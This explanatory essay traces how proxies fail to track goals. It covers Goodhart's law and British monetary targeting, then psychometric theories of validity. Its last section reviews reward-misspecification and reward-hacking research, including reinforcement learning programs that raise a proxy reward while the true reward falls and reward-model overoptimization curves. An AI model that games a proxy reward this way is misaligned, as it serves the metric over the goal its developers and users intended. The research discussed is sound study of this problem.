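# Proxies that never tracked the intended goal, before any optimization pressure

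## What does it mean for a proxy never to have tracked its goal?

A proxy (M) is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal (G) that they cannot measure directly, or cannot measure in time. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and cities use arrests in place of crime. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) say in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that every metric is only a proxy for what its users care about.

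A proxy can fail in two ways. It may track the goal well until people start trying to raise the proxy, and then stop tracking it because of their efforts. This is Goodhart's law, and the breakdown of the relationship is a Goodhart effect. Or it may be an initially invalid proxy, which did not track the goal for the use its owners had in mind even before anyone optimized it. The two failures look much alike from the outside, because in both the proxy rises and the goal does not.

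A proxy M tracks a goal G if, among the cases where someone intends to use M, higher values of M go with higher values of G. The usual measure of this is the correlation, r. To compute it, statisticians multiply each case's distance from the average on M by its distance from the average on G, average the products, and divide by the two standard deviations (the typical spread of each quantity). The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1, the cases fall on a rising straight line, so M gives G exactly. Below 0, higher values of M tend to go with lower values of G. At 0, there is no straight-line trend, though there may still be a curved relationship. A correlation applies only to a particular group of cases at a particular time, and it doesn't show why the two quantities move together.

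Optimization pressure is any selection, training or intervention that raises M. An employer who hires the top scorers applies it, and so does a student who crams. Thomas and Uminsky point out that machine learning is mostly this, because training a model means adjusting it until a chosen number improves.

### Goodhart's remark and the British money supply

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated what is now called Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the remark to a paper he later reprinted, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), he wrote that he had meant it as a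 joke and that it rested on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked the amount of money in an economy to nominal income (total income at current prices), and so to inflation. Central banks in the early 1970s could not control inflation directly, so they targeted the money stock instead. Money can be defined in many ways, and each country tended to pick the definition whose past relationship with incomes looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever definition a country had chosen as its target.

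Luck can explain some of that disappointment without any optimization pressure. If a central bank picks the definition with the best record, part of that record will be luck, which will not last. But losing that luck would only bring the chosen definition back to the level of the others, and the pattern Goodhart reported was a fall below them.

Britain chose M3, a broad measure made up mostly of bank deposits. Fforde, an adviser to the Bank's Governor, recalled in *Setting monetary objectives* (1982) that data from the 1960s had suggested an adequately reliable relationship between M3 and nominal income. Then in 1971 the authorities lifted direct controls on bank lending, and the banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. M3 grew much faster than incomes, and the statistical work of the 1960s "proved useless". This happened before the government announced Britain's first published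 target in the autumn of 1976, a year after Goodhart's joke. The Conservative government that took office in 1979 built its strategy against inflation around the target. In 1980 M3 overshot its target range in the middle of a steep recession, and the authorities cut interest rates anyway.

The relationship did not come back. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the record in an October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*. The velocity of broad money, meaning nominal income divided by the money stock, had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, but since 1980 it had fallen by about 4% a year. The government had hit two of its last six annual targets for sterling M3, one of them only after raising the range. A year before the lecture, according to Hansard, the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, had declined to force M3 back into its range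 because other indicators did not justify the squeeze. In his March 1987 Budget speech (Hansard, 1987), he gave up an explicit target for broad money. After a period of using the exchange rate to guide policy, Britain adopted a target for inflation itself, a change that a later Governor reviewed in the Bank of England's *Evolution of the monetary framework* (1997).

It is hard to say how much of this was Goodhart's law. Fforde and Leigh-Pemberton both attributed much of the trouble to changes in banking, such as the end of exchange controls in 1979 and the banks' move into mortgages, which would have disturbed M3 whether or not anyone was targeting it. Some of the trouble does fit the law. When the authorities limited the growth of bank deposits, business moved to channels that neither the limits nor the statistics covered, and Fforde wrote of "cosmetic" manipulation of the target. Meanwhile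 inflation, which the policy was meant to reduce, fell from a peak above 20% to around 3%, even though M3 did not behave as expected. It is clearer that economists had measured a relationship between M3 and incomes before governments tried to use it for control.

### From a regularity to a slogan

Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities. The glossary entry in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes that she was writing about examination results. She argued that the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less the degree separates one student from another. Goodhart's entry credits Keith Hoskin with extending the idea beyond economics before Strathern did.

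Strathern's version of Goodhart's law differs from the original in two ways. First, Goodhart described an observed regularity, so there had to be data with a pattern in it. Strathern's version mentions only "a measure", and only the word "ceases", which is easy to miss, implies that the measure was once good. As a result, anyone with a disappointing number can cite Goodhart without showing that the number was ever useful. Second, her version covers every target, while Goodhart was describing a relationship between two different things.

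Dan Davies makes the second complaint in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, and the temperature is still a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a very good measure of whether a campaign against smallpox is working, even when that number is the target. Davies concludes that Goodhart's law is about proxies, and that people should target what they care about where they can.

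His last example is less convincing. He calls "teaching to the test" a case of pure Goodhart's law, but adds that a better name for it would be not testing for the outcomes you want, which is a different problem. Goodhart's law applies if test scores once tracked learning and drilling broke the link. But if the test never covered the outcomes anyone wanted, there was no regularity to collapse, and drilling only exposed a flaw the test already had.

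### Four ways for a working proxy to break

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, identified at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Height and basketball will illustrate all of them.

- In regressional Goodhart, choosing the cases with the highest proxy also chooses whatever else pushes the proxy up. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example stands 6′3″.
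- In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy directly, but the proxy was never what produced the goal. A person who notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball in order to grow, makes this mistake.
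- In adversarial Goodhart, other people with aims of their own manipulate the proxy. Aspiring professionals can lie about their height.

Demski and Garrabrant add in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the four types tend to appear in sequence as optimization grows stronger, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. In all the basketball cases, height and skill are correlated among ordinary people before anything goes wrong.

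### A typing test and a handshake

Suppose a firm hiring clerks to enter records has two proxies for how well an applicant will do the job: a typing test on a fixed passage, and an interviewer's rating of the applicant's handshake as firm or limp. In the first year the firm hires all 200 applicants regardless of their results, and after six months it finds that 100 of them are good clerks. Of the 100 who passed the typing test, 80 are good clerks. Of the 100 with a firm handshake, 50 are good clerks.

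The next year, another 200 people apply. They are just like the first 200, except that they have learned what the firm looks for. Four in five of those who would have failed the typing test rehearse the passage at home and pass, and four in five of those who would have had a limp handshake practise a firm one. The firm again hires everybody so that it can test its proxies.

| Proxy | Applicants | Number who pass | Good clerks among those who pass | Good clerks among those who fail | Correlation with being a good clerk |
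|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing test | Unaware | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.6 |
| Typing test | Aware | 180 | 96 (53%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.2 |
| Handshake | Unaware | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 |
| Handshake | Aware | 180 | 90 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 |

The typing test suffered an adversarial Goodhart effect. In the first year it raised the share of good clerks from 50% to 80%, but in the second it raised it only to 53%. The handshake rating did no better than drawing lots in either year. Applicants gamed it just as hard as the typing test, but this made no difference because the rating had never helped to identify good clerks. A manager who arrived in the second year would need the first-year figures to tell the two cases apart. Without them, the manager would see two popular measures with suspiciously high pass rates, both nearly useless, and might well apply the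 slogan to both.

A proxy can also start out negatively correlated with its goal, which is worse than no correlation. Suppose the interviewer also rates self-assurance, and the most self-assured applicants happen to be the ones who never check their work. Of the 100 applicants rated as self-assured, 30 are good clerks, compared with 70 of the other 100. The correlation is −0.4, and a firm that hires on this rating does worse than one that ignores it. Gaming the rating helps the firm in this case. If four in five of the diffident applicants learn to act self-assured, the share of good clerks among those who pass rises from 30% to 48%, because the rating is now less misleading.

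A proxy can begin with a strong relationship to its goal, no relationship, or an inverse one. Only a strong relationship leaves much for a Goodhart effect to destroy. Many real proxies fall between strong and none. Thomas and Uminsky describe a medical example that Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined in 2017 by looking for the entries in patients' medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, rather than who had had a stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use health care a lot. The billing code is surely related to strokes, so it is a flawed proxy rather than an empty one. But the flaw was in the data before anyone trained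 a model on it, and no patient or doctor had gamed anything.

### What easing off can and cannot do

Whether a proxy tracked its goal at the start matters because the standard remedies for Goodhart's law either reduce optimization pressure or hide the proxy from people who might game it. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret and settling for high but not extreme values. Demski and Garrabrant describe a formal version of the second idea, the quantilizer, which picks at random from, for example, the top 1% of options in a trusted set instead of taking the best one.

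Simple arithmetic shows when such remedies can work. If the relationship between proxy and goal is linear, cases chosen to be z standard deviations above average on the proxy will be, on average, r × z standard deviations above average on the goal, where r is the correlation between the two. Selecting harder raises z, but r falls if people respond by gaming the proxy. Suppose a typing test has a continuous score and the correlations from the table. If a firm takes only applicants two standard deviations above average, everyone rehearses, and the firm gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations of job performance. If it asks for only one standard deviation, and that is too low a bar to make rehearsing worthwhile, it gains more, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Writing a new passage every week would work better still, because the firm could then select hard and keep the correlation of 0.6.

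For the handshake rating, r is zero, and so is anything multiplied by it. Even if the firm keeps the rating secret, applies it gently or changes interviewers every morning, half its clerks will be good, as they would have been with no rating. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats metric design as two distinct but connected problems: finding a metric more closely related to the true goal, and stopping people from gaming the gap that remains. Secrecy and randomization address the second problem. A firm that blames gaming for the failure of its handshake rating will spend money on such measures and get no better clerks. A firm can also make the opposite mistake. If it concludes from the second-year typing results that typing never mattered, it will discard a test that, with a fresh passage, would raise the share of good clerks to 80%.

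Selecting less strongly on the self-assurance rating does reduce the harm. At r = −0.4, selecting applicants two standard deviations above the mean lowers average performance by 0.8 standard deviations, and selecting them one above lowers it by 0.4. The harm falls to zero only when the firm stops using the rating. The firm could do better by reversing the rating and hiring diffident applicants, 70% of whom are good clerks. The reversed rating would be positively correlated with performance, but applicants would then have a reason to act diffident.

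## What makes a measure valid?

The firm in the typing example could calculate its correlations because, after six months, it knew which clerks were good. Many goals have no such record. For example, nobody has a list of how intelligent or anxious people really are to check a new test against. Psychologists call an attribute they cannot observe directly a construct, and they call the procedure that turns it into a number an operationalization. An IQ test is one operationalization of intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Psychologists have disagreed for about a century over what this requires, and whether some failed proxies ever worked depends on which answer one accepts.

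### Anything it correlates with

Under an early definition, a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, shows that a test can meet this definition without being useful. A test-maker could define extroversion as talking in a loud voice and ask people whether they talk too loudly. The test would measure what its maker intended but wouldn't help anyone choose telemarketers. In 1946, the psychologist J. P. Guilford offered a rule that anyone with data could apply: "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates."

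For some purposes, a correlation is enough. An employer who asks applicants to arrange blocks does not care about blocks, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, but the score may predict something the employer does care about. Guilford's rule also gives sensible results in the hiring example, where the first-year typing test (correlation 0.6) counts as valid for picking good clerks and the handshake rating (correlation 0) does not.

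Correlation is a poor check on a test's validity when there is nothing trustworthy to correlate the test with. Bandalos notes that if a perfect measure of a construct existed, there would often be no reason to write a new test. Jenkins, who helped the US Navy develop tests for selecting combat pilots during the Second World War, warned that investigators may settle for a convenient criterion that is only a small part of the performance they want. Flying skill was easy to score, unlike judgment and emotional adjustment. A test that predicted flying skill would have looked valid, even though flying skill was itself only a proxy for performance as a combat pilot.

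Guilford's rule also counts too many measures as valid. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh argue in *Validity and Truth* that if measurement is nothing more than correlation, then everything measures everything else to some extent and all tests are valid. Jane Loevinger complained in 1957 that correlations with a criterion contribute no more to psychology than rules for boiling an egg contribute to chemistry. A cook who knows only that an egg takes four minutes can't predict that it will take longer on a mountain, and someone who knows only that a proxy correlates with a goal can't predict when the correlation will fail.

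### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl discuss tests that have no fully trustworthy criterion. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

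Testing more predictions can help show what a test measures. In the example, scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the test measuring ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that links a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network. Confidence in a test should grow as more of its results match the network's predictions, especially when those predictions concern very different kinds of behaviour.

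This account can explain how a measure comes to replace the criterion first used to judge it. People first judged heat by touch, and the mercury column was credible partly because it agreed with touch. The column then proved more consistent, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained this consistency, and nobody would now use touch to correct a thermometer.

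Cronbach and Meehl also treat experiments that try to raise scores as evidence about validity. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, that supports the test as a measure of intellectual ability. If it improves only the score, the test has poor validity for that purpose. By this standard, the typing test on a fixed passage already had a weakness in its first year, before any applicant had rehearsed the passage.

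A failed prediction, however, is hard to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the theory of the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed, and Cronbach and Meehl leave the investigator to judge which. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom raises a more basic objection in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He argues that psychology's networks are too loose to single out any one construct. Suppose that, in theory, intelligent people know more and commit fewer crimes, and that an IQ test correlates 0.5 with general knowledge and −0.4 with months spent in prison. These correlations fit the theory, but they might fit just as well if the test measured years of schooling.

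In one of Cronbach and Meehl's own examples, a personality scale based on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality also gave high scores to professional actors and to hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Cronbach and Meehl took this as support for the scale, because clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted both results. But a theory that allows high scores in such different groups does not exclude very much. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers test their measures against a theoretical network at all, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

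### Reliable and wrong

A measure can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduce the difference between reliability and validity with the example of a person's height. They write the nth measurement as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the person's true height and εₙ is the error on that occasion. If the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. Reliability corresponds roughly to how little the errors vary from one measurement to the next, and validity to whether they average zero.

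A tape measure with its first two centimetres missing adds 2 cm to everyone's height, and repeating the measurement only makes people more confident in the wrong figure. It would still rank people correctly, because the error is the same for everyone. Errors that differ between groups are worse because they also distort comparisons. Both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more, so self-reports exaggerate the difference between the sexes no matter how many are collected.

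Unreliability is easier to notice than invalidity. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that much in a year, so at least one of the scores must have been badly wrong. Two scores of 96 would have raised no suspicion, but they would not have shown that the model measured teaching ability.

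### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Their procedure is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the measures with one another. This gave researchers a procedure they could carry out, which the nomological network had not done, as Trochim notes in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

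One of their examples comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, who measured schoolchildren's personality traits both by asking classmates and by giving a word-association test. These are the correlations for honesty and school drive, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

| | Honesty (classmates) | School drive (classmates) | Honesty (word test) | School drive (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
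| Honesty (classmates) | (0.80) | | | |
| School drive (classmates) | 0.78 | (0.89) | | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.12 | 0.08 | (0.38) | |
| School drive (word test) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | (0.36) |

Convergent validity requires measures of the same trait to agree. The two measures of honesty correlate only 0.12, and the two measures of school drive only 0.16. Discriminant validity requires measures of different traits to agree less than measures of the same trait. The honesty measures fail this test because classmates' ratings of honesty correlate more with the word test for school drive (0.15) than with the word test for honesty (0.12). The school drive measures narrowly pass that comparison. Both pairs fail badly when compared with the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.78 for the classmates' ratings and 0.32 for the word test. With three or more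 traits, Campbell and Fiske would also check that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern across methods.

The word test was so unreliable that it could not have correlated strongly with anything. In the standard theory of test scores, the highest correlation two measures can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for the two measures of honesty is √(0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 0.55. The actual correlation is far lower, so unreliability doesn't fully explain it. The classmates' ratings of honesty and school drive, however, correlate at 0.78, close to their ceiling of √(0.80 × 0.89) ≈ 0.84. The children were probably reporting one general impression of each classmate under two names. A researcher with only the ratings would have seen reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.89 and no sign of a problem.

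A test can also be invalid because its scores correlate too strongly with scores on a test of something else. In data that R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, three parts of a test of social intelligence correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with parts of a test of mental alertness, so there was little sign that social intelligence was a separate trait.

The same kind of table works for any set of scores, including those of AI models on benchmarks, as long as the methods really differ. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, which US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with other scores that also treat arrests as crimes. That agreement would look like convergent validity, even though some arrests are mistaken and many crimes never lead to an arrest.

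### Too narrow and too broad

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued against dividing validity into types. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he treats correlations with a criterion, the content of the questions and the fit with theory as evidence about one thing, the meaning of the scores. He also includes the consequences of using a test, the most disputed part of his account. He describes two threats to validity, both present to some degree in every test.

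Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a measure of pilots would if it covered flying skill but not judgment. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant difficulty lowers some scores. For example, if a test of subject knowledge is written in needlessly difficult prose, poor readers will score lower than their knowledge warrants. Irrelevant easiness raises some scores, as when a clue in the format gives away an answer or a musician taking a sight-reading test has already practised the piece.

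When applicants rehearsed the typing passage at home, their efforts to pass introduced irrelevant easiness into the test. The test could have had the same fault from the start, for example if half of the first year's applicants had learned to type from a textbook that contained the passage. Messick's two threats describe what is wrong with a score, whether or not optimization pressure caused the fault.

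Messick would disagree with Guilford about a subject-knowledge test written in difficult prose. If a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, the test may predict performance very well, and the reading is relevant for that purpose. The test still mismeasures how much poor readers know. But people have to agree on the construct before they can call anything irrelevant to it. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard.

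Messick defines validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support an interpretation. Borsboom replies that this confuses validity, which he considers a fact about the test, with validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. If a proxy's flaw is discovered late, then on Messick's view people could have been right to call it valid until then, given the evidence they had, while on Borsboom's view it was invalid all along. Only on Borsboom's view can we ask whether a proxy ever worked, as opposed to whether people once had good reason to think so.

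### Causes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much shorter definition in *The concept of validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because heat makes mercury expand. On this view, correlations can help researchers discover validity, but validity does not consist of correlations or usefulness. Borsboom's dissertation gives the example of a well-known intelligence test that comes in a heavy box, which makes it useful for hitting people on the head but does not make it a valid measure of intelligence.

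The definition makes validity a yes-or-no matter and leaves reliability and bias to be judged separately. In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) thinks this leaves out too much, because test scores have several causes. Intelligence may affect an IQ score, but so may the chance to practise similar questions beforehand. The causal definition counts the test as valid as long as intelligence has some effect, however much practice has distorted the results. Shepard agrees with Borsboom and his co-authors that a test needs a theory of how people arrive at their answers, and she also dislikes constructs that rest only on a table of correlations. But she objects that parents and judges who hear that a test is valid will assume someone has checked it for bias.

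In *Valid for What?* (2020), the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can judge an instrument without knowing what it is for. If a test is valid only when all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, cause variations in the scores, no real intelligence test qualifies. Its limited number of questions can't capture every difference in intelligence, and mood and motivation also affect the answers. But if the attribute needs only some effect on the scores, too many instruments qualify. For example, if intelligence slightly affects income, and income affects the size of people's houses, a surveyor's tape would be a valid instrument for measuring intelligence.

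The professional standards for testing in the United States likewise define validity in terms of the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Shepard links this wording to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black employees, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The Court's objection would have applied even if the tests had measured intelligence very well. A proxy can be valid for one attribute but have no demonstrated connection to its owner's goal, even when nobody is gaming it.

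### Hair length as a measure of height

These accounts disagree most clearly about a proxy that correlates with its goal by accident. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) mentions hair length and intelligence as variables with no relevant connection. Height makes an easier example, because it differs by sex. In a hypothetical group of 100 men and 100 women, the men average 176 cm and the women 162 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm within each sex. Eighty of the men and 20 of the women have short hair. Within each sex, hair length is unrelated to height, but in the group as a whole, short-haired people average 173.2 cm and long-haired people 164.8 cm. Being male correlates at 0.6 with short hair and about 0.7 with height, so short hair correlates with height at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

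By Guilford's rule, short hair is a valid measure of height in this group, and also of grip strength and anything else that differs between men and women.

In Cronbach and Meehl's account, whether a measure passes depends on how much theory is available. If the network contains only the facts that tall people tend to weigh more and have bigger feet, short hair will pass as a measure of height, because in a mixed group it correlates with both weight and foot size. A fuller network would also include the facts that tall women have bigger feet than short women and that haircuts don't make people taller, and short hair fails on both. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons can reveal the problem with less theory. If being male has a correlation of 0.8 with grip strength, and hair again makes no difference within each sex, short hair has a correlation of 0.48 with grip strength, which is higher than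 its correlation with height.

Suppose we score people's height by their hair, with shorter hair earning a higher score. Much of the variation in the scores would be what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. A tall man with a ponytail scores too low for reasons unrelated to his height, and a short woman with cropped hair scores too high. The score is not a valid measure of height, though it has some value as a predictor, since a person who sees two strangers from behind and has to guess which is taller will guess better by looking at their hair.

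The causal definition rules out hair length as a measure of height, even if the two had a correlation of 0.9, because being tall does not make people cut their hair. Larroulet Philippi notes that several philosophers also accept measures that only share a common cause with the attribute, such as a happiness questionnaire used to measure well-being. On that view hair length could qualify, since sex influences both hair length and height.

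Tracking a goal is close to being valid by Guilford's rule, except that tracking depends on the intended use. Short hair therefore tracks height in the mixed group but is an initially invalid proxy for anyone choosing among women. The causal account is a better guide to what will happen under pressure. Suppose a basketball camp starts to favour applicants with short hair, and four in five of the long-haired applicants of each sex get it cut. Their heights don't change, but the correlation between short hair and height falls from 0.42 to 0.14. On Guilford's view, this is a Goodhart effect, because the haircuts spoiled a measure that had been valid. On the view of Borsboom and colleagues, short hair was a rough guide to the applicants' sex and had never been a measure of height.

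## How can an initially invalid proxy be told from one that broke under pressure?

A scout who visits the basketball camp after the haircuts will find a correlation of only 0.14 between short hair and height. The scout can't tell from that figure alone whether hair length was ever a better guide to height. To find out, the scout would need cases from before the haircuts, a way to vary the pressure and observe what happens to the goal, or an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

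### Cases that nobody selected

The most direct test is to measure M and G in a sample that was not selected by score and in which nobody had a reason to raise the scores. The firm in the typing example had such a sample in its first year, when it hired everybody. Real organisations seldom collect one, but the US Army's air arm did during the Second World War, after its psychologists, under John Flanagan, had built a battery of 20 tests for assigning aircrew. Cucina and Bowling (2016), in *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology*, describe a study in which 1,143 enlistees went to pilot training whatever their scores, although the usual rules would have excluded 42% of them. Higher scorers were more likely to complete the training and less likely to have accidents, so the battery predicted success in training across the whole range of recruits. This does not establish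 whether it predicted performance in combat, for which completing training was itself a proxy.

Simulations make the check easier, because a researcher can write down the goal as well as the proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They gave their programs nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, diabetes treatment and a video game. They compared each flawed reward with the true one twice, when training was less than 1% complete and when the program was earning its highest proxy reward. In most cases the two rewards had a strong positive correlation, but some programs still earned less true reward as they got better at earning the proxy. The exception was a motorway junction where the proxy was average speed and the goal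 was short commutes. The correlation there was negative, and negatively correlated pairs led to the worst results.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build the check into their definition of reward hacking, in which a program earns its proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. They count something as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward under a "base policy", roughly the behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. Optimizing the negative of the true reward would also lower the true reward, but they argue that such a reward "was not a good 'proxy' in the first place".

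Their traffic example shows how much the result depends on the sample. Like Pan and colleagues, they used average speed as a proxy for commuting time, but they took their cases from a model of ordinary human driving and found a clear positive correlation. Pan and colleagues took theirs from programs in training and compared whole runs instead of single moments. An investigator has to decide whose driving the proxy was meant for before asking whether average speed ever tracked commuting time.

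### The goal as pressure grows

Someone who can't find unselected cases may still be able to vary the optimization pressure. If a proxy tracked its goal, light pressure should improve results on the goal, and heavier pressure may later undo the gain. An initially invalid proxy produces no early gain. As pressure increases, results would stay flat with the handshake rating and fall with the self-assurance rating.

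The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers of chatbots often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. Human choices are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose scores served as the goal. They had it choose between the answers in 100,000 pairs and used most of these choices to train the proxies, smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, separately using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

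The gold score first rose and then fell. To measure pressure, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the distribution of answers moves away from that of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold score (set to zero at the start), they fitted two formulas:

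Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β how fast that gain declines. Both vary by proxy and method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more pressure.

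Noise alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) extra points of gold score, or half a point if the two variances are equal. As Var(Z) grows relative to Var(X), this slope approaches zero, which is the flat curve of an invalid proxy, but it never turns negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produced answers unlike any in the proxies' training data.

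Some of Gao and colleagues' reward models barely worked even before optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. In one check, their average loss, a penalty for bad predictions, was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000, while giving both answers even odds every time would score 0.693. Using a model trained on so few comparisons to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised the gold score little, and going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help. Gao and colleagues also trained two very small reward models that performed near chance, and left them out of the fits because they were off the trend. The rise and fall in gold score is therefore a finding about proxies that worked to begin with. The reinforcement learning formula is also least reliable near d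 = 0, where this diagnosis depends on it most. Its slope is infinite at that point, and Gao and colleagues think the formula probably doesn't hold nearby.

The gold model is a stand-in too. For one test question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, which got a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a laboured sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, but it got a higher gold score, 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

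Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the theory Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log C, K), where C is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on C with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, although a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxies. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%. With no comparisons,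 their exact bound is zero however far the policy moves, so the curve cannot rise.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured three points on such a curve for each of five tasks: the true reward of the base policy, of a policy trained on the proxy with a penalty for diverging from the base policy, and of a policy trained on the proxy alone. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with the best penalty | Proxy alone |
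|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.15 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −10.24 | −29.57 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −47.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.94 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 9.17 | 2.35 |

In all five tasks, restrained optimization helped and unrestrained optimization did harm, as one would expect if the proxies worked at first and then broke. The middle column slightly overstates the benefit because it shows whichever penalty gave the highest true reward, but this selection is unlikely to explain why the traffic penalty fell by half. Someone who had only the first and last columns would see only a decline, and could not rule out a proxy that was bad from the start.

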